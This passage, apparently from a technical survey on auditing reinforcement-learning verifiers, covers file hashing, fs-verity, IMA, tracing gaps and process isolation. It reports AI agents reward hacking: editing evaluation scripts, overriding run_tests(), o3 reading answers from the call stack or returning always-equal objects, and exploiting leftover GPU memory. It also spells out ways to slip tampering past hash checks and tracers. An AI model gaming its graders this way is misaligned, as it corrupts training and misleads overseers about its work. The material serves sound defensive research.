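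Bao and colleagues state that they haven't measured how often labels reach files they shouldn't or miss files they should. They say two case studies are their only test of the tracking. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar markers and reports overheads of 0.2 to 3.5%. Two versions of the tool each reconstructed a chain of writing, renaming and reading in 30 out of 30 runs on each of two types of processor. But every run repeated the same scripted chain, so the results are evidence that the tool is repeatable, not that it rarely makes errors.

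Neither group applied its labels to a verifier, so the claim that they would help there is an untested inference from how the tools work. In the Terminal-Bench attack, the fake `curl` would receive the agent's label when the agent wrote it. When the verifier executed the file, the tool would log the transfer of the label, even though the file was at the expected path. That would trigger an alarm set for labelled files outside the submitted set.

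The alarm has to depend on the file, not the process. Pytest must read `out.txt`, which the solution wrote, so under AgentLoupe's rules pytest would take on the agent's label in every honest run and pass it to `report.json` and then to `grade.py`. Recording only the last writer of each file avoids this, because the report's last writer would be pytest.

Knowing which process last wrote a file is not enough to detect the SWE-bench attack, however. The benchmark applies the patch after the agent has finished, so the last process to write `conftest.py` is `git`, which the benchmark started. With inherited labels, `git` would take the agent's label from the patch file and pass it to the files it writes, but only if the label was preserved when the patch was moved to the grading container. A simpler method is for the benchmark to mark the patching step in the trace and treat everything `git` writes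 during that step as the candidate's work.

A record of which process last wrote each file can also miss a rename. If the agent moves an unmodified system program to the path of a tool the verifier uses, the verifier runs the wrong program, but the file's last writer is still whoever built the sandbox image. Cui and colleagues record a rename without adding a marker to the file, so a check of markers alone would miss the swap. The tracer should record the last process to change each path as well as the last to change each file's contents.

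Labels in kernel memory can disappear too, as Cui and colleagues' markers do if the kernel drops the inode from memory or the machine restarts. Copying a sandbox to another machine for grading would presumably lose them as well. Container software can partly make up for this loss because it typically keeps the original image read-only and puts changed files in a separate layer. A grader file in that layer has changed since someone built the image, though the layer doesn't show who changed it.

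### Files the candidate may write

Some tasks require the agent to write tests, repair a build or edit a configuration file. The verifier then has to load files written during the agent's turn, and an alarm that fired on every such load would flag every honest run of these tasks.

In BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues' monitoring system, each task declares which files may pass from the agent to the scoring process. For example, a task about matching customer records allows only one file of results. If a permitted file contains executable code, the system still treats it as coming from the agent until a rule specifically clears it.

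In one of their cases, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. The agent was allowed to submit changes to the proof's source code, and it used them to switch off part of the checker. The verifier ran in a separate environment, applied the changes, rebuilt the project and returned a 1. Every file it loaded was either approved or properly submitted, so neither the sorting nor the record of writers would have flagged a problem.

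An exception should specify what a file may contain as well as its path. A task might ask the agent to add a dependency to `pyproject.toml`, but that file can also hold pytest's settings. The verifier could accept the new dependency and take the pytest settings from its own copy. *RewardHackingAgents* includes a stricter arrangement, in which the agent may edit the evaluation code but the benchmark computes the score with a clean copy from outside. The trace should then show that the scoring process loaded the clean copy and not the edited one.

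When the task is to write tests, the verifier can run them on a correct program and several faulty ones, and reward those that pass only on the correct one. The manifest still lists the verifier's code, the sample programs and the expected verdicts. The candidate's tests should load only in child processes, isolated from the process that computes the reward.

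## Integrity hashing of grader files

A trace can show that pytest opened `/work/expected.txt`, but an altered file at that path would produce the same trace entry. To check whether the file held the approved bytes, an analyst compares a hash of its contents with one recorded before training. In a shared sandbox, the file can change between this check and the verifier's read, so the timing of the check also matters.

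### Digests, manifests and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a digest, a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing a single character gives an unrelated one. No one is known to have found two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so a match is good enough evidence that the contents are identical. The older functions MD5 and SHA-1 are no longer reliable for this, because researchers have produced different files that share a digest.

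A manifest pairs the path of each grader file with its digest. Part of one for the sorting task might look like this, with invented digests cut to four characters:

```
/work/grade.py              3fa1
/work/tests/test_sort.py    9c07
/work/expected.txt          e24d
/usr/bin/python3            71b8
```

If `solution.py` copies its own output over `expected.txt`, the file's digest changes to, say, `05b9`, and the comparison fails.

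Hashing every file on the manifest doesn't reveal an added file, such as the `conftest.py` in the attack on SWE-bench Verified, so the comparison has to start from the files the verifier loaded.

A Merkle tree condenses the whole manifest into one digest. Let H be the hash function. Each file's entry combines its path and its digest, so that swapping the contents of two files also changes the result:

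```
a = H("/work/grade.py", 3fa1)
b = H("/work/tests/test_sort.py", 9c07)
c = H("/work/expected.txt", e24d)
d = H("/usr/bin/python3", 71b8)

root = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )
```

A change to `expected.txt` alters c, then H(c, d), then the root. The trainer can therefore store the root, one short string, with each reward to identify the exact version of every grader file. Someone who has `expected.txt` and trusts the root can also check that file alone, using only d and H(a, b) to recompute the root and compare. Checking one of n files takes about log₂ n extra digests, so a manifest of 1,024 files requires 10.

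*Kettle* (2026) describes a system for verifiable software builds that uses a record of this kind. The record contains digests of the source code, the lockfile (the list of exact dependency versions) and the build tools, with a Merkle root over all of them. A processor with a protected execution mode signs a report that includes the record's digest, so a reader doesn't have to trust the machine's operator. A verifier's manifest could have the same parts, with the tests in place of the source code.

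### When to compute the digest

In an honest run of `grade.py`, pytest opens `expected.txt` only after `solution.py` has finished. A digest taken before the run therefore says nothing about the period in which the candidate's code was active. Hashing at other times leaves other gaps:

| Time of hashing | Interval left uncovered | A change that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | From the hash to the verifier's last read | `solution.py` overwrites `expected.txt` while it runs |
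| After the run | From the start of the run to the hash | A process alters the file and restores it after pytest has read it |
| Before and after | Everything between the two hashes | The same alteration and restoration |
| When the verifier opens the file | From the hash to the last read of that open file | A background process overwrites the file after pytest opens it |
| At every read | None | None, provided the digest is the approved one |

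Here is how a solution could defeat hashing before and after the run:

```
1  Auditor hashes expected.txt: e24d, a match
2  solution.py writes a wrong list to out.txt and to expected.txt
3  solution.py leaves a background process running and exits
4  pytest reads both files and finds them equal
5  The background process writes the right list back to expected.txt
6  Auditor hashes expected.txt: e24d, a match
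```

A complete trace of the sandbox would contain the writes in lines 2 and 5, which the two digests miss.

in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of software production, has a command-line tool that works in this before-and-after way. It hashes the files present before a command, called materials, and those present afterwards, called products, and signs the list. That suits a build machine where nobody expects a hostile program to run in between. A verifier runs untrusted code as part of its job.

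A hash mismatch after the run can also mislead. Pytest loads `test_sort.py` before it starts the solution, so if the solution then edits that file, the edit comes too late to affect the verdict. The solution tampered with a test, but the reward still came from the approved version. The trace shows whether the edit happened before or after pytest loaded the file.

A verifier usually reads a small text file well under a millisecond after opening it. But the kernel maps shared libraries into memory and fetches pages from disk as the program needs them, so a change made minutes after a library is opened can still reach the verifier.

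The program that computes the digests and the manifest that records them should both be on the host, because an agent that can replace `curl` can also replace `sha256sum` or edit a manifest stored in the sandbox.

### fs-verity

fs-verity is a Linux kernel feature that checks a file's contents as processes read them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*, a program asks the file system to build a Merkle tree over one file and store it with that file. The kernel then makes the file read-only and checks all reads against the tree.

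The leaves of this tree are blocks of the file, usually 4,096 bytes each. A SHA-256 digest takes up 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit in one block. For an interpreter of 8 MiB, the tree has these levels:

2,048 data blocks → 16 blocks of digests → 1 block of digests → root

When a process reads a data block from disk, the kernel hashes the block and compares the result with the digest stored one level up in the tree. It then checks each higher level the same way until it reaches a block it has already checked. According to Debian's *fsverity.rst*, a later copy of the same document, the nearest digest block is already in memory and checked 127 times out of 128 during sequential reads. For large files, the tree takes up less than 1% extra disk space. `expected.txt` is 10 bytes and fits in one block, so the root is the hash of that block padded with zeros.

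If the bytes don't match the tree, the `read` call fails. A process that has mapped the file into memory instead receives a signal that normally kills it. The kernel can report the file's digest equally quickly for any file size. This digest covers the tree's root and the file size, so it differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, and the manifest has to list it separately.

fs-verity doesn't establish by itself that the file is the approved one. No process can write to a protected file, but a process can still rename or delete it and put an ordinary file at the same path. A trusted program therefore has to obtain the digest of the file that the verifier actually opened, compare it with the manifest, and reject any grader file that lacks fs-verity. A fanotify listener could do this before letting the opening go ahead. Since the contents can't change afterwards, no gap remains between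 the digest and the read.

fs-verity works on ext4 and f2fs from Linux 5.4 and on btrfs from 5.15. On ext4, an administrator must first enable the feature for the file system. Copies of a protected file are not protected, so a pipeline that copies the tests into each sandbox must enable fs-verity on each copy.

Containers complicate this further because they usually rely on overlayfs, a kernel feature that puts a writable upper layer over the image's read-only lower ones. When a process opens a lower file for writing, overlayfs first copies it to the upper layer, and processes in the container use the copy from then on. As a result, pytest can read an altered, unprotected copy while the original stays intact in the image, protected by fs-verity.

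The Linux kernel documentation on overlayfs describes a `verity` option, which is off by default. It applies when the upper layer holds only a file's metadata, such as its owner and permissions, and the contents remain in the lower layer. overlayfs then records the lower file's digest and checks it whenever a process opens the file. The option doesn't prevent a process from making a full copy by writing to the file.

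### The Integrity Measurement Architecture

The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as processes open, execute or map them. An administrator sets the policy, and the IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax* distinguishes rules that measure a file from rules that appraise it. Measuring adds the file's digest to a log and to a register in the machine's security chip, the TPM, so that later edits to the log can be detected. Appraising checks the file against a hash or signature stored with it, and the kernel can refuse access if they don't match.

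The default policy in the Linux kernel documentation's *ima policy* measures all programs, all files that processes map as executable code, and all files that root opens for reading. That covers the Python interpreter and its shared libraries. It leaves out `test_sort.py` unless the verifier runs as root, because Python opens a test file as ordinary data. If the verifier has its own account, number 1500, this rule adds everything that the account reads:

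```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ uid=1500
```

An analyst then compares the log with the approved digests. According to *IMA Policy* in the IMA documentation, files that change often have no approved digest. In the sorting task, these include `out.txt` and `report.json`, so the analyst has to judge them by which process wrote them.

IMA hashes a file when a process opens it, so another process may change the contents before the verifier reads them. IMA partly addresses this by recording a violation when one process has a file open for reading while another has it open for writing. A violation on a grader file means the logged digest may not match the bytes the verifier read.

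IMA's main weakness for training is that it keeps one log for the whole machine, which makes it better evidence about the machine's software than about one episode. An entry for `expected.txt` doesn't identify the sandbox that opened the file, and IMA normally logs an unchanged file only once, so later episodes that read it leave no entry. The Linux Kernel Security Subsystem's *IMA Namespacing design considerations* sets out the goal of giving each container its own IMA. Berger posted a set of patches toward this for Linux 6.0, but there is no sign that the standard kernel has adopted them. One Linux kernel Patchwork proposal would keep the single log and mark each entry with a container's number, which is closer to what tracing a verifier requires.

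### dm-verity and read-only images

dm-verity applies a Merkle tree to a whole storage device, such as a disk image with all the grader files on it. The device is read-only, and the kernel checks each block it reads against a single root. No process can edit, rename or replace a file on the image, which removes fs-verity's weakness. Correcting one test requires a new image with a new root. That is inconvenient for the people who maintain the tests, but it gives every version an identifier.

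The host's administrator has to set up the device before the sandbox starts. If the container software then adds a writable upper layer, altered copies can hide the originals again. It is safer to mount the grader files through overlayfs with no upper layer, which makes the mount read-only, or as a separate read-only directory, and to give the candidate another directory to write in. An analyst still has to check the trace for `mount` calls that cover the grader files.

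Many sandboxes can also share one store of files. A small layer protected by dm-verity holds the file names and expected digests, and a lower layer supplies only the file contents, which the kernel checks against those digests. According to the kernel documentation, the lower layer then doesn't have to be trusted.

A read-only mount without dm-verity stops the same writes from inside the sandbox, but it doesn't detect disk corruption or changes to the stored image.

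### Witness

Software builders also need to know which files a program really used. Witness, a tool from the in-toto project, runs a command, traces it and signs a record of what happened. Yadav and Vishwakarma (2026), in *in-toto Attestations for What Really Happens in Your Build Pipeline, with Witness*, presented it as a way to make inventories of software components more accurate. To use it on the sorting task, an engineer would turn tracing on in the configuration file and run:

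```
witness run --step grade -o grade.json -- python3 grade.py
```

Witness' *commandrun* (2024) defines the fields of the record. For each process it can hold the process number, the parent's number, the command line, the digest of the program and a list of opened files with their digests. An invented entry for pytest might contain:

```
"processid": 4102,
"parentpid": 4101,
"openedfiles": {
    "/work/tests/test_sort.py": {"sha256": "9c07..."},
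    "/work/out.txt":            {"sha256": "e24d..."},
    "/work/expected.txt":       {"sha256": "e24d..."}
}
```

An analyst could compare this directly with the manifest. The digests of `out.txt` and `expected.txt` are equal, so the two files matched byte for byte when Witness hashed them.

The format leaves out much of what a verifier audit needs. The file list has no times, return values or byte counts, so it can't show that pytest read `out.txt` after the solution wrote it. It also allows only one digest per path in each process. If pytest opened `expected.txt` twice and the contents changed in between, one of the two digests would be lost. Because Witness hashes the file separately from the process that reads it, its digests also have the gap described above for hashing a file when it is opened.

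in-toto's *Witness* (2025) still marks process tracing as experimental, and the sample configuration in SBOMit's *Getting Started*, a guide to a related tool, has it switched off. Without tracing, Witness records digests only before and after the command. Witness can trace through ptrace or eBPF, and Sahay (2026) reports a median slowdown of 12.4% for an eBPF version on 98 open-source projects, a figure for software builds and not for verifiers.

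### The RewardHackingAgents experiment

*RewardHackingAgents* (March 2026) measured what hashes and file logs contribute when an agent can edit the code that scores it. The agent has to improve a machine-learning model in a directory that contains a training script, an evaluation script called `evaluate.py`, and a reference script that computes the score independently. The three tasks are predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small images from CIFAR-10, and judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive.

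The researchers looked for two kinds of cheating. In evaluator tampering, the agent changes how `evaluate.py` computes or reports the score. In leakage, the training code reads the test data or its answers. The detectors combined a hash of the evaluation code, a file log kept inside the episode's own process, and the two scores. The researchers treated a difference in scores as inconclusive without other evidence.

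They ran every combination of the three tasks, two language models and four regimes. The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion. Scripted attackers tried both kinds of cheating in 120 episodes per model and regime. Two "natural" agents, which received only an instruction to improve the score, ran for 240 episodes per model and regime between them. The results were the same for both models:

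| Regime | Source of the score | Reading test data in training | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Natural episodes compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mutable | The agent's copy of `evaluate.py` | Allowed | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| evalhashlock | A clean copy outside the directory | Allowed | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| train_deny | The agent's copy of `evaluate.py` | Blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
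| full_locked | A clean copy outside the directory | Blocked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each defence stopped one kind of cheating and had no effect on the other, so the scripted attacker always succeeded at at least one kind unless both defences were on. The natural agents never tried to read the test data.

The 50% figure is evidence that agents can edit `evaluate.py` without being prompted to, but it is poor evidence of how often a typical agent would do so. Any patch that modified the file counted as an attempt, whatever the agent's reason. The figure also pools two agents, and the paper doesn't report them separately, so the rate could be exactly one half because one agent edited the script in every episode and the other never did.

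A control agent that made no changes ran for another 120 episodes per model and regime, with no false alarms in the 960 episodes. In the mutable regime, the reported and reference scores disagreed in 7 of TinyLlama's 120 episodes and 4 of Qwen's, but the rule for inconclusive cases kept these from counting as cheating. An agent that does nothing is an easy control, though, and the control runs did not include an honest agent that fixes a bug in `evaluate.py`, which would change the hash.

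Using both defences increased the median running time of the control episodes by about 2% over the mutable regime. For the natural agents, the two regimes that score from a clean copy added 25 to 31%. Hashing can account for very little of this, because hashing a script of a few kilobytes takes well under a millisecond. The paper attributes the difference to the natural agents triggering more rounds of evaluation, each of which required further checks and another computation of the trusted score. Both figures probably exclude the time spent keeping the file log, since the mutable regime also kept one.

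Both models are small and old by current standards, and stronger ones may behave differently. The threat model is also narrow, leaving out sandbox escapes, poisoned training data and score manipulation that doesn't change the hashes, for example through a file that `evaluate.py` depends on. The file log runs inside the Python process and can miss reads by child processes, so in the sorting task it could miss every file that `solution.py` opened. The paper suggests system-call tracing as a remedy.

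### Scoring from a pristine copy

In the evalhashlock regime, the tampering failed because the benchmark ignored the agent's changed `evaluate.py` and computed the score with its own copy. Despite the regime's name, the hash only recorded that the agent had changed the file.

The difference between detecting and preventing tampering matters in training. If a hash comparison finds an altered test, the trainer can't use the reward and must decide what to do with the episode. If the comparison finishes after the model's update, the false reward has already affected the model. Grading with a pristine copy of the tests produces a score the trainer can use immediately.

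In the sorting task, the trainer would take `solution.py` out of the model's sandbox, start a new sandbox from the approved image, and run `grade.py` there. Background processes, fake tools and edited tests would stay in the old sandbox. But the solution still runs during grading and could overwrite `expected.txt` in the new one, so the trainer needs to make the grader files read-only there also, or keep `expected.txt` outside the sandbox and compare the output itself.

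A pristine copy protects only the scoring code. Scripted leakage succeeded every time under evalhashlock, so the clean script correctly scored a model whose training code had read the test data. The attack on SWE-bench Verified also still worked in a clean environment, because the submitted patch included `conftest.py`.

Hashing remains useful alongside a pristine copy. It can catch an outdated or wrongly built image, whose tests are unmodified but belong to the wrong version. Hashes of the files in the agent's sandbox also reveal tampering attempts that no longer affect the score. In *RewardHackingAgents*, the natural agents edited the evaluator just as often when the edits had no effect, and the scores alone would not have shown this.

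Neither method improves the tests. If `test_sort.py` compares only the lengths of the two lists, its digest still matches and the pristine copy has the same fault. A team can, however, use the manifest to record which version of the tests it has checked, by filing the results of its known-wrong-answer probes under the manifest's Merkle root. Any edit to a test then produces a new root with no results attached, and the team can withhold that version from training until it has rerun the probes.

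## Whether the trace is complete and authentic

If a genuine trace contains a `read` of `out.txt` by pytest, then pytest read the file. If the trace has no such record, either pytest never read the file or the tracer lost the record, so a missing record is evidence only if the trace is complete.

Much of a verifier audit depends on events being absent from the trace, such as `grade.py` starting `solution.py` or a stray process writing to `expected.txt`. If the trace loses an event, a run that performed the verification can look as if it skipped it, or the one write that changed the result can go unnoticed.

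### How events get lost

An eBPF tracer loses an event when it can't reserve space for it in the ring buffer, usually because the buffer is full. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a reservation can also fail when the buffer has space, if the program is running in a non-maskable interrupt and can't get the buffer's lock. The tracer should count failed reservations, because the buffer's fill level doesn't reveal all of them.

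Falco, an open-source security monitor that can collect system calls through eBPF, reports how many events it drops in the kernel. A sample message in Falco's *Actions For Dropped System Call Events* shows one drop alongside 1,181 events. That is less than 0.1%, but the message doesn't identify the lost call or the process that made it. If it was the call that opened an added `conftest.py`, the trace has lost the best evidence of the attack. On a host with hundreds of sandboxes, one such message means that the trace of any episode running in that second may be incomplete. The version of Falco described there can ignore the drop, log it, raise an alert or exit. Exiting would be a bad choice for training because every later episode would go untraced.

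auditd's default queue of 64 entries is small for this work. Grubb, in *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)*, warns that bursts of activity can overrun it, and pytest produces such a burst whenever it starts and opens hundreds of files. The kernel doesn't have to discard records at once. According to *auditctl(8)*, it can first wait for space in the queue, by default for up to 60 seconds. If the queue is still full, the kernel consults a failure setting, which tells it to do nothing, print a message or halt the whole machine. The manual recommends halting for secure environments, but on a training host that would end every episode on the machine.

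A longer queue is usually a better remedy than making system calls wait. Waiting preserves records, but it could push a legitimate verifier past its time limit. The kernel keeps a running total of the time system calls have spent waiting, which administrators can reset to detect new delays (Grubb, *audit_reset_backlog_wait_time_actual(3)*). A trainer could check this total before blaming a timeout on the candidate solution.

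A loss counter of zero doesn't prove that the log is complete. In *Backlog not working with kernel 3.10* (2021), a user stopped auditd and then created files that should have triggered records. The status command showed no lost or waiting records, though it gave auditd's process number as 0, which means that auditd wasn't running. The events never reached the log, even after auditd started again. Records can also be lost after they leave the kernel. Grubb (2013) points out in *What constitutes -f failure?* that the failure setting covers only the kernel, and that auditd's own configuration governs errors outside it. If the disk fills up, the kernel may deliver every record and count no losses while auditd writes nothing.

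strace has no such buffer, since it stops the process at each call it records. Its gaps come at the start and the end. If an engineer attaches strace to a worker that is already running, the trace lacks everything the worker did before. If strace crashes, the kernel normally lets the traced processes continue without it. ptrace has an option that kills them instead, which suits a verifier because the episode then ends without an untraced reward.

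### "Did not happen" or "unknown"

To conclude anything from a missing line, an analyst needs to know where the trace begins and ends and whether it has gaps.

To show that the trace covers the whole run, the host writes a start marker before it launches `grade.py` and an end marker after the last of the verifier's processes has exited. With auditd, the host can write these markers with `auditctl -m`, which sends a text message to the log. The message passes through the audit system like other records, so its arrival is a small test that logging works. Sending one requires a privilege that root normally has and the sandbox should not have. strace writes its own end marker for each process, a closing line that gives the exit code or the signal that killed the process.

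Sequence numbers reveal events missing from the middle of a trace. The tracer gives each event in the sandbox the next number before trying to store it, so if the buffer is full, that number never reaches the log. A trace with events 1 to 17 and 19 to 40 has lost event 18. If the tracer numbered events only after storing them, the series would be unbroken and the loss wouldn't show. Sequence numbers alone can't reveal that the last few events are missing, so the end marker should include the last number issued. macOS seems to use the same idea. A question on Apple's developer forum, *EndpointSecurity and events dropping*, links the numbers on its security messages to events that the kernel produced too quickly for the monitoring program.

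A loss counter is a cruder substitute. The analyst compares its value at the start and the end, and a rise means that something may be missing but doesn't show where. On the QNX operating system, *secpolev_get_dropped_count()* counts fragments of events, and its documentation warns that the number can't even show whether any events were lost.

Suppose the trace of a sorting episode has no line in which pytest reads `out.txt`:

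| State of the trace | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Both markers, every number, no rise in the loss counter | Pytest did not read the file through any call the tracer covers |
| One gap, before `solution.py` started | Pytest did not read the new output, since an earlier read couldn't have contained it |
| One gap, between the solution's first write and pytest's report | Unknown |
| No sequence numbers, and a higher loss counter | Unknown |
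| No end marker | Unknown for the period after the last record |

The audit therefore needs "unknown" as a result of its own, beside "confirmed" and "failed".

### Calls the tracer does not cover

A call that the tracer was not set up to record leaves no gap in the trace's sequence numbers. The best-known examples involve asynchronous interfaces such as io_uring. A tracer that watches only ordinary calls may record a program setting up io_uring but not the file requests that follow. The audit system has separate rules for io_uring that can cover these requests. Security-module hooks can also cover them, because the kernel checks permission to open a file however the request arrives. Few verifiers need io_uring, so the simplest remedy is to block it in the sandbox.

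A tracer that copies a path argument from a process's memory can record the wrong path, because the text can change before the kernel uses it. Recording what the kernel resolved the path to, such as the inode or the path of the returned descriptor, avoids this problem. Audit rules on a path already work by inode. When files are later mounted under a watched directory, the `-q` option of *auditctl(8)* makes the kernel treat them as part of that directory.

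### Inside the sandbox or on the host

The strace command recommended earlier writes to `/trace/grade.txt`. If strace and that file are both inside the sandbox, a candidate solution with root access can stop the tracer or rewrite its output. A process running under the same account as strace could do the same without root. Markers and sequence numbers don't help in this case, because anyone who can edit the file can edit them too.

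An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so a tracer on the host can record every system call made inside it. Root in the container normally has no control over that tracer unless the container is privileged, which gives it many of the host administrator's powers and makes it a poor choice for running submitted code. *auditctl(8)* describes a lock, `-e 2`, that prevents anyone from changing the audit settings until the machine restarts, so the team has to write rules in advance that fit all episodes.

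gVisor is a sandbox that puts a second kernel, itself an ordinary program, between the container and the host. When pytest opens `out.txt`, gVisor's kernel handles the call. The host's tracer records only the calls that gVisor makes for its own purposes, which don't match the container's calls one for one. Applied to such a trace, the rule for execution would flag every honest episode, since no line shows Python opening `solution.py`. The evidence has to come from gVisor's own tracing, which can send selected events to a program outside the sandbox. Root in the container can't switch this off without first breaking into gVisor's kernel.

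A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so the host can observe the program that runs the machine and the machine's disk and network traffic, but not individual system calls. The tracer therefore has to run inside the machine, where a process with root access can stop it. A team can run the candidate solution without root access and send each trace record out of the machine as soon as it is made. An intruder who later gains root can then stop the tracer but can't change the records already sent. Grading in a fresh virtual machine also helps, because nothing the agent did to the old kernel carries over.

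### Protecting the log

The log belongs on the host or on a separate machine, in a directory that no sandbox can reach. To detect later edits, the tracer can chain the records with a hash function H:

h₀ = H(episode number, manifest root)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Each digest depends on all the records before it. If someone changes, removes or reorders record 18, h₁₈ and every later digest no longer match. The starting value ties the log to one episode and one version of the grader files, so nobody can present an honest episode's trace as the trace of a different episode.

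Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute its hash chain, so the trainer should store the final digest and the number of records somewhere else, for instance with the reward. This also exposes a log that someone has cut short. During a long episode, the tracer can send out intermediate digests every few seconds.

The chain protects records only after the tracer has written them. It can't restore a lost event, and a false record from a compromised tracer would enter the chain like any other.

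### In-process tampering and the run_tests() experiment

Even a complete and authentic trace has a large limitation, because it doesn't record in-process tampering. If the candidate solution runs in the same process as the verifier, it can change the verifier's functions or data in memory without making a system call.

In a 2025 experiment, a model learned to replace the function that graded its answers. Researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The environment defined a function named `run_tests()`, which contained the test cases, then ran the model's code in the same namespace and called `run_tests()` to grade the answer. Python keeps only the latest definition of a name, so if the answer contained its own `run_tests()`, the environment called that one. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not that the model could replace it.

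Before training, the model exploited the flaw or tried to in 0.09% of answers. It discovered the flaw after about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers to the evaluation problems passed only its own version of the tests, and about 14% more were correct but replaced the function anyway. When the researchers trained the same model without the flaw, the rate stayed near zero. They built the flaw deliberately, so the figures don't indicate how common such flaws are. They did consider it close to mistakes that designers of real environments could make.

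An invented trace of such a verifier might be:

```
1  6201 execve("/usr/bin/python3", ["python3", "check.py"], ...) = 0
2  6201 openat(..., "solution.py", O_RDONLY) = 3
3  6201 read(3</work/solution.py>, ..., 4096) = 612
4  6201 exit_group(0) = ?
```

An honest answer and an answer that replaces `run_tests()` both produce these four calls. The real tests call the submitted function and compare its results in memory, and the replacement does nothing, so neither adds a line to the trace. The text of `solution.py` differs, and a search for `run_tests` would find this hack but miss a solution that altered some other function.

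### What METR observed in o3

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported similar behaviour from a much stronger model, OpenAI's o3. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes three programs o3 wrote that interfered with their own scoring.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast GPU program. Its function searched the call stack, the record of functions in progress, for the right answer that the scoring code had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. Both actions took place in memory. An honest solution would have sent work to the GPU, but programs usually submit such work through mapped memory without a system call each time, so the trace might not reveal that this work was missing. It might still contain a clue, because Triton, the language the task required, normally compiles a program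 on first use by starting another program and writing files. The absence of these calls would be suspicious, unless an earlier run had left a compiled copy.

In another run, o3 returned an object that counted as equal to anything, so the scoring code got a match when it compared the object with the right answer. Neither a real comparison nor a rigged one makes a system call, so the trace would look the same.

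The third program replaced the function that evaluates Rust solutions with one that always reported success. A trace should expose this hack. Rust is compiled, so an honest evaluation would presumably start a compiler and then the compiled program, and the replacement starts neither. A tracer misses in-process tampering only when the replaced step would have made no distinctive system calls.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function there. The HCAST figure comes from an earlier version of o3. METR thinks its counts may be well below the true number, since each of its two detection methods missed cases that the other found.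 o3 was being evaluated rather than trained, so the false scores did not change the model.

### Sakana AI's correction

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that uses language models to write faster GPU programs. The company claimed speeds 10 to 100 times those of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, on common operations. Outside analysts couldn't reproduce the gains. In an apology quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and used it to avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". The corrected paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), says this happened in "a small percentage of cases" and credits a Twitter user with helping to find the exploit.

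Neither statement explains the exploit in detail, but it may resemble the case in which a submission to KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana AI used, found the reference answer in leftover GPU memory. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write GPU programs, traces a similar fault to the order of the runs. The benchmark ran the reference program immediately before the submitted one, so a submission that computed only part of the answer could pass because the rest was still in memory. PyTorch can reuse a freed block of GPU memory without making a system call, so the trace would not show the reuse. The researchers fixed the fault by running the submitted program first.

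Another figure from Sakana AI reflects weaknesses in the benchmark tasks, not changes to the verifier's memory. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that their average speedup on KernelBench fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times once they removed flawed tasks. On one such task, an intermediate step always gave 1.0, so a program could hard-code that constant and skip the step.

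### Checks from within, and a separate process

Some benchmarks check for tampering from inside the process that runs the submission. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) compares the memory addresses of critical functions before and after it runs a submission, counts active threads, and requires the output to be fully computed. The last check is a response to submissions that postponed all their work until the correctness check, after the timer had stopped. These checks add little overhead, but they cover only the functions on a list, and they run in the same process as the code they are meant to catch.

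*CANN Bench* (2026), which tests programs for Huawei's Ascend processors, gives credit for speed only if the evaluator can observe the submitted program running on the processor. This provides evidence about the device that system calls don't, but it is reliable only if the submission can't tamper with the profiling tools.

A stronger remedy is to run the solution in a process of its own. The verifier sends it the input through a pipe, reads the answer from another pipe and makes the comparison itself. Suppose the submitted program returns the list unsorted and also defines a false `run_tests()`. An invented trace would be:

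```
1  6301 clone(...) = 6302
2  6302 execve("/usr/bin/python3", ["python3", "solution.py"], ...) = 0
3  6301 write(4<pipe:[90417]>, "5 3 8 1 2\n", 10) = 10
4  6302 read(0<pipe:[90417]>, "5 3 8 1 2\n", 4096) = 10
5  6302 write(1<pipe:[90418]>, "5 3 8 1 2\n", 10) = 10
6  6302 exit_group(0) = ?
7  6301 read(5<pipe:[90418]>, "5 3 8 1 2\n", 4096) = 10
8  6301 openat(..., "expected.txt", O_RDONLY) = 6
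9  6301 read(6</work/expected.txt>, "1 2 3 5 8\n", 4096) = 10
10 6301 write(1<pipe:[90419]>, "0\n", 2) = 2
```

The false `run_tests()` exists only in process 6302 and disappears when that process exits. The wrong list has to pass through a pipe, where the tracer records it in lines 5 and 7, and the verifier returns 0.

The same boundary would have stopped o3's programs. The right answer wouldn't be on the solution's call stack, an object that compares equal to everything would have to become plain numbers to pass through the pipe, and a replaced evaluator would affect only the solution's own copy. For GPU tasks, the reference program should also run in a different process from the submission, or after it as in *Kevin*. *Kevin* isolated the evaluation partly so that a crash in a submitted program wouldn't stop the training run.

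Problems like LeetCode's require a function instead of a complete program. For these, a small wrapper in the solution's process can read the inputs, call the function and print the results. The solution can tamper with the wrapper, but the wrapper doesn't contain the right answers and can't assign the reward.

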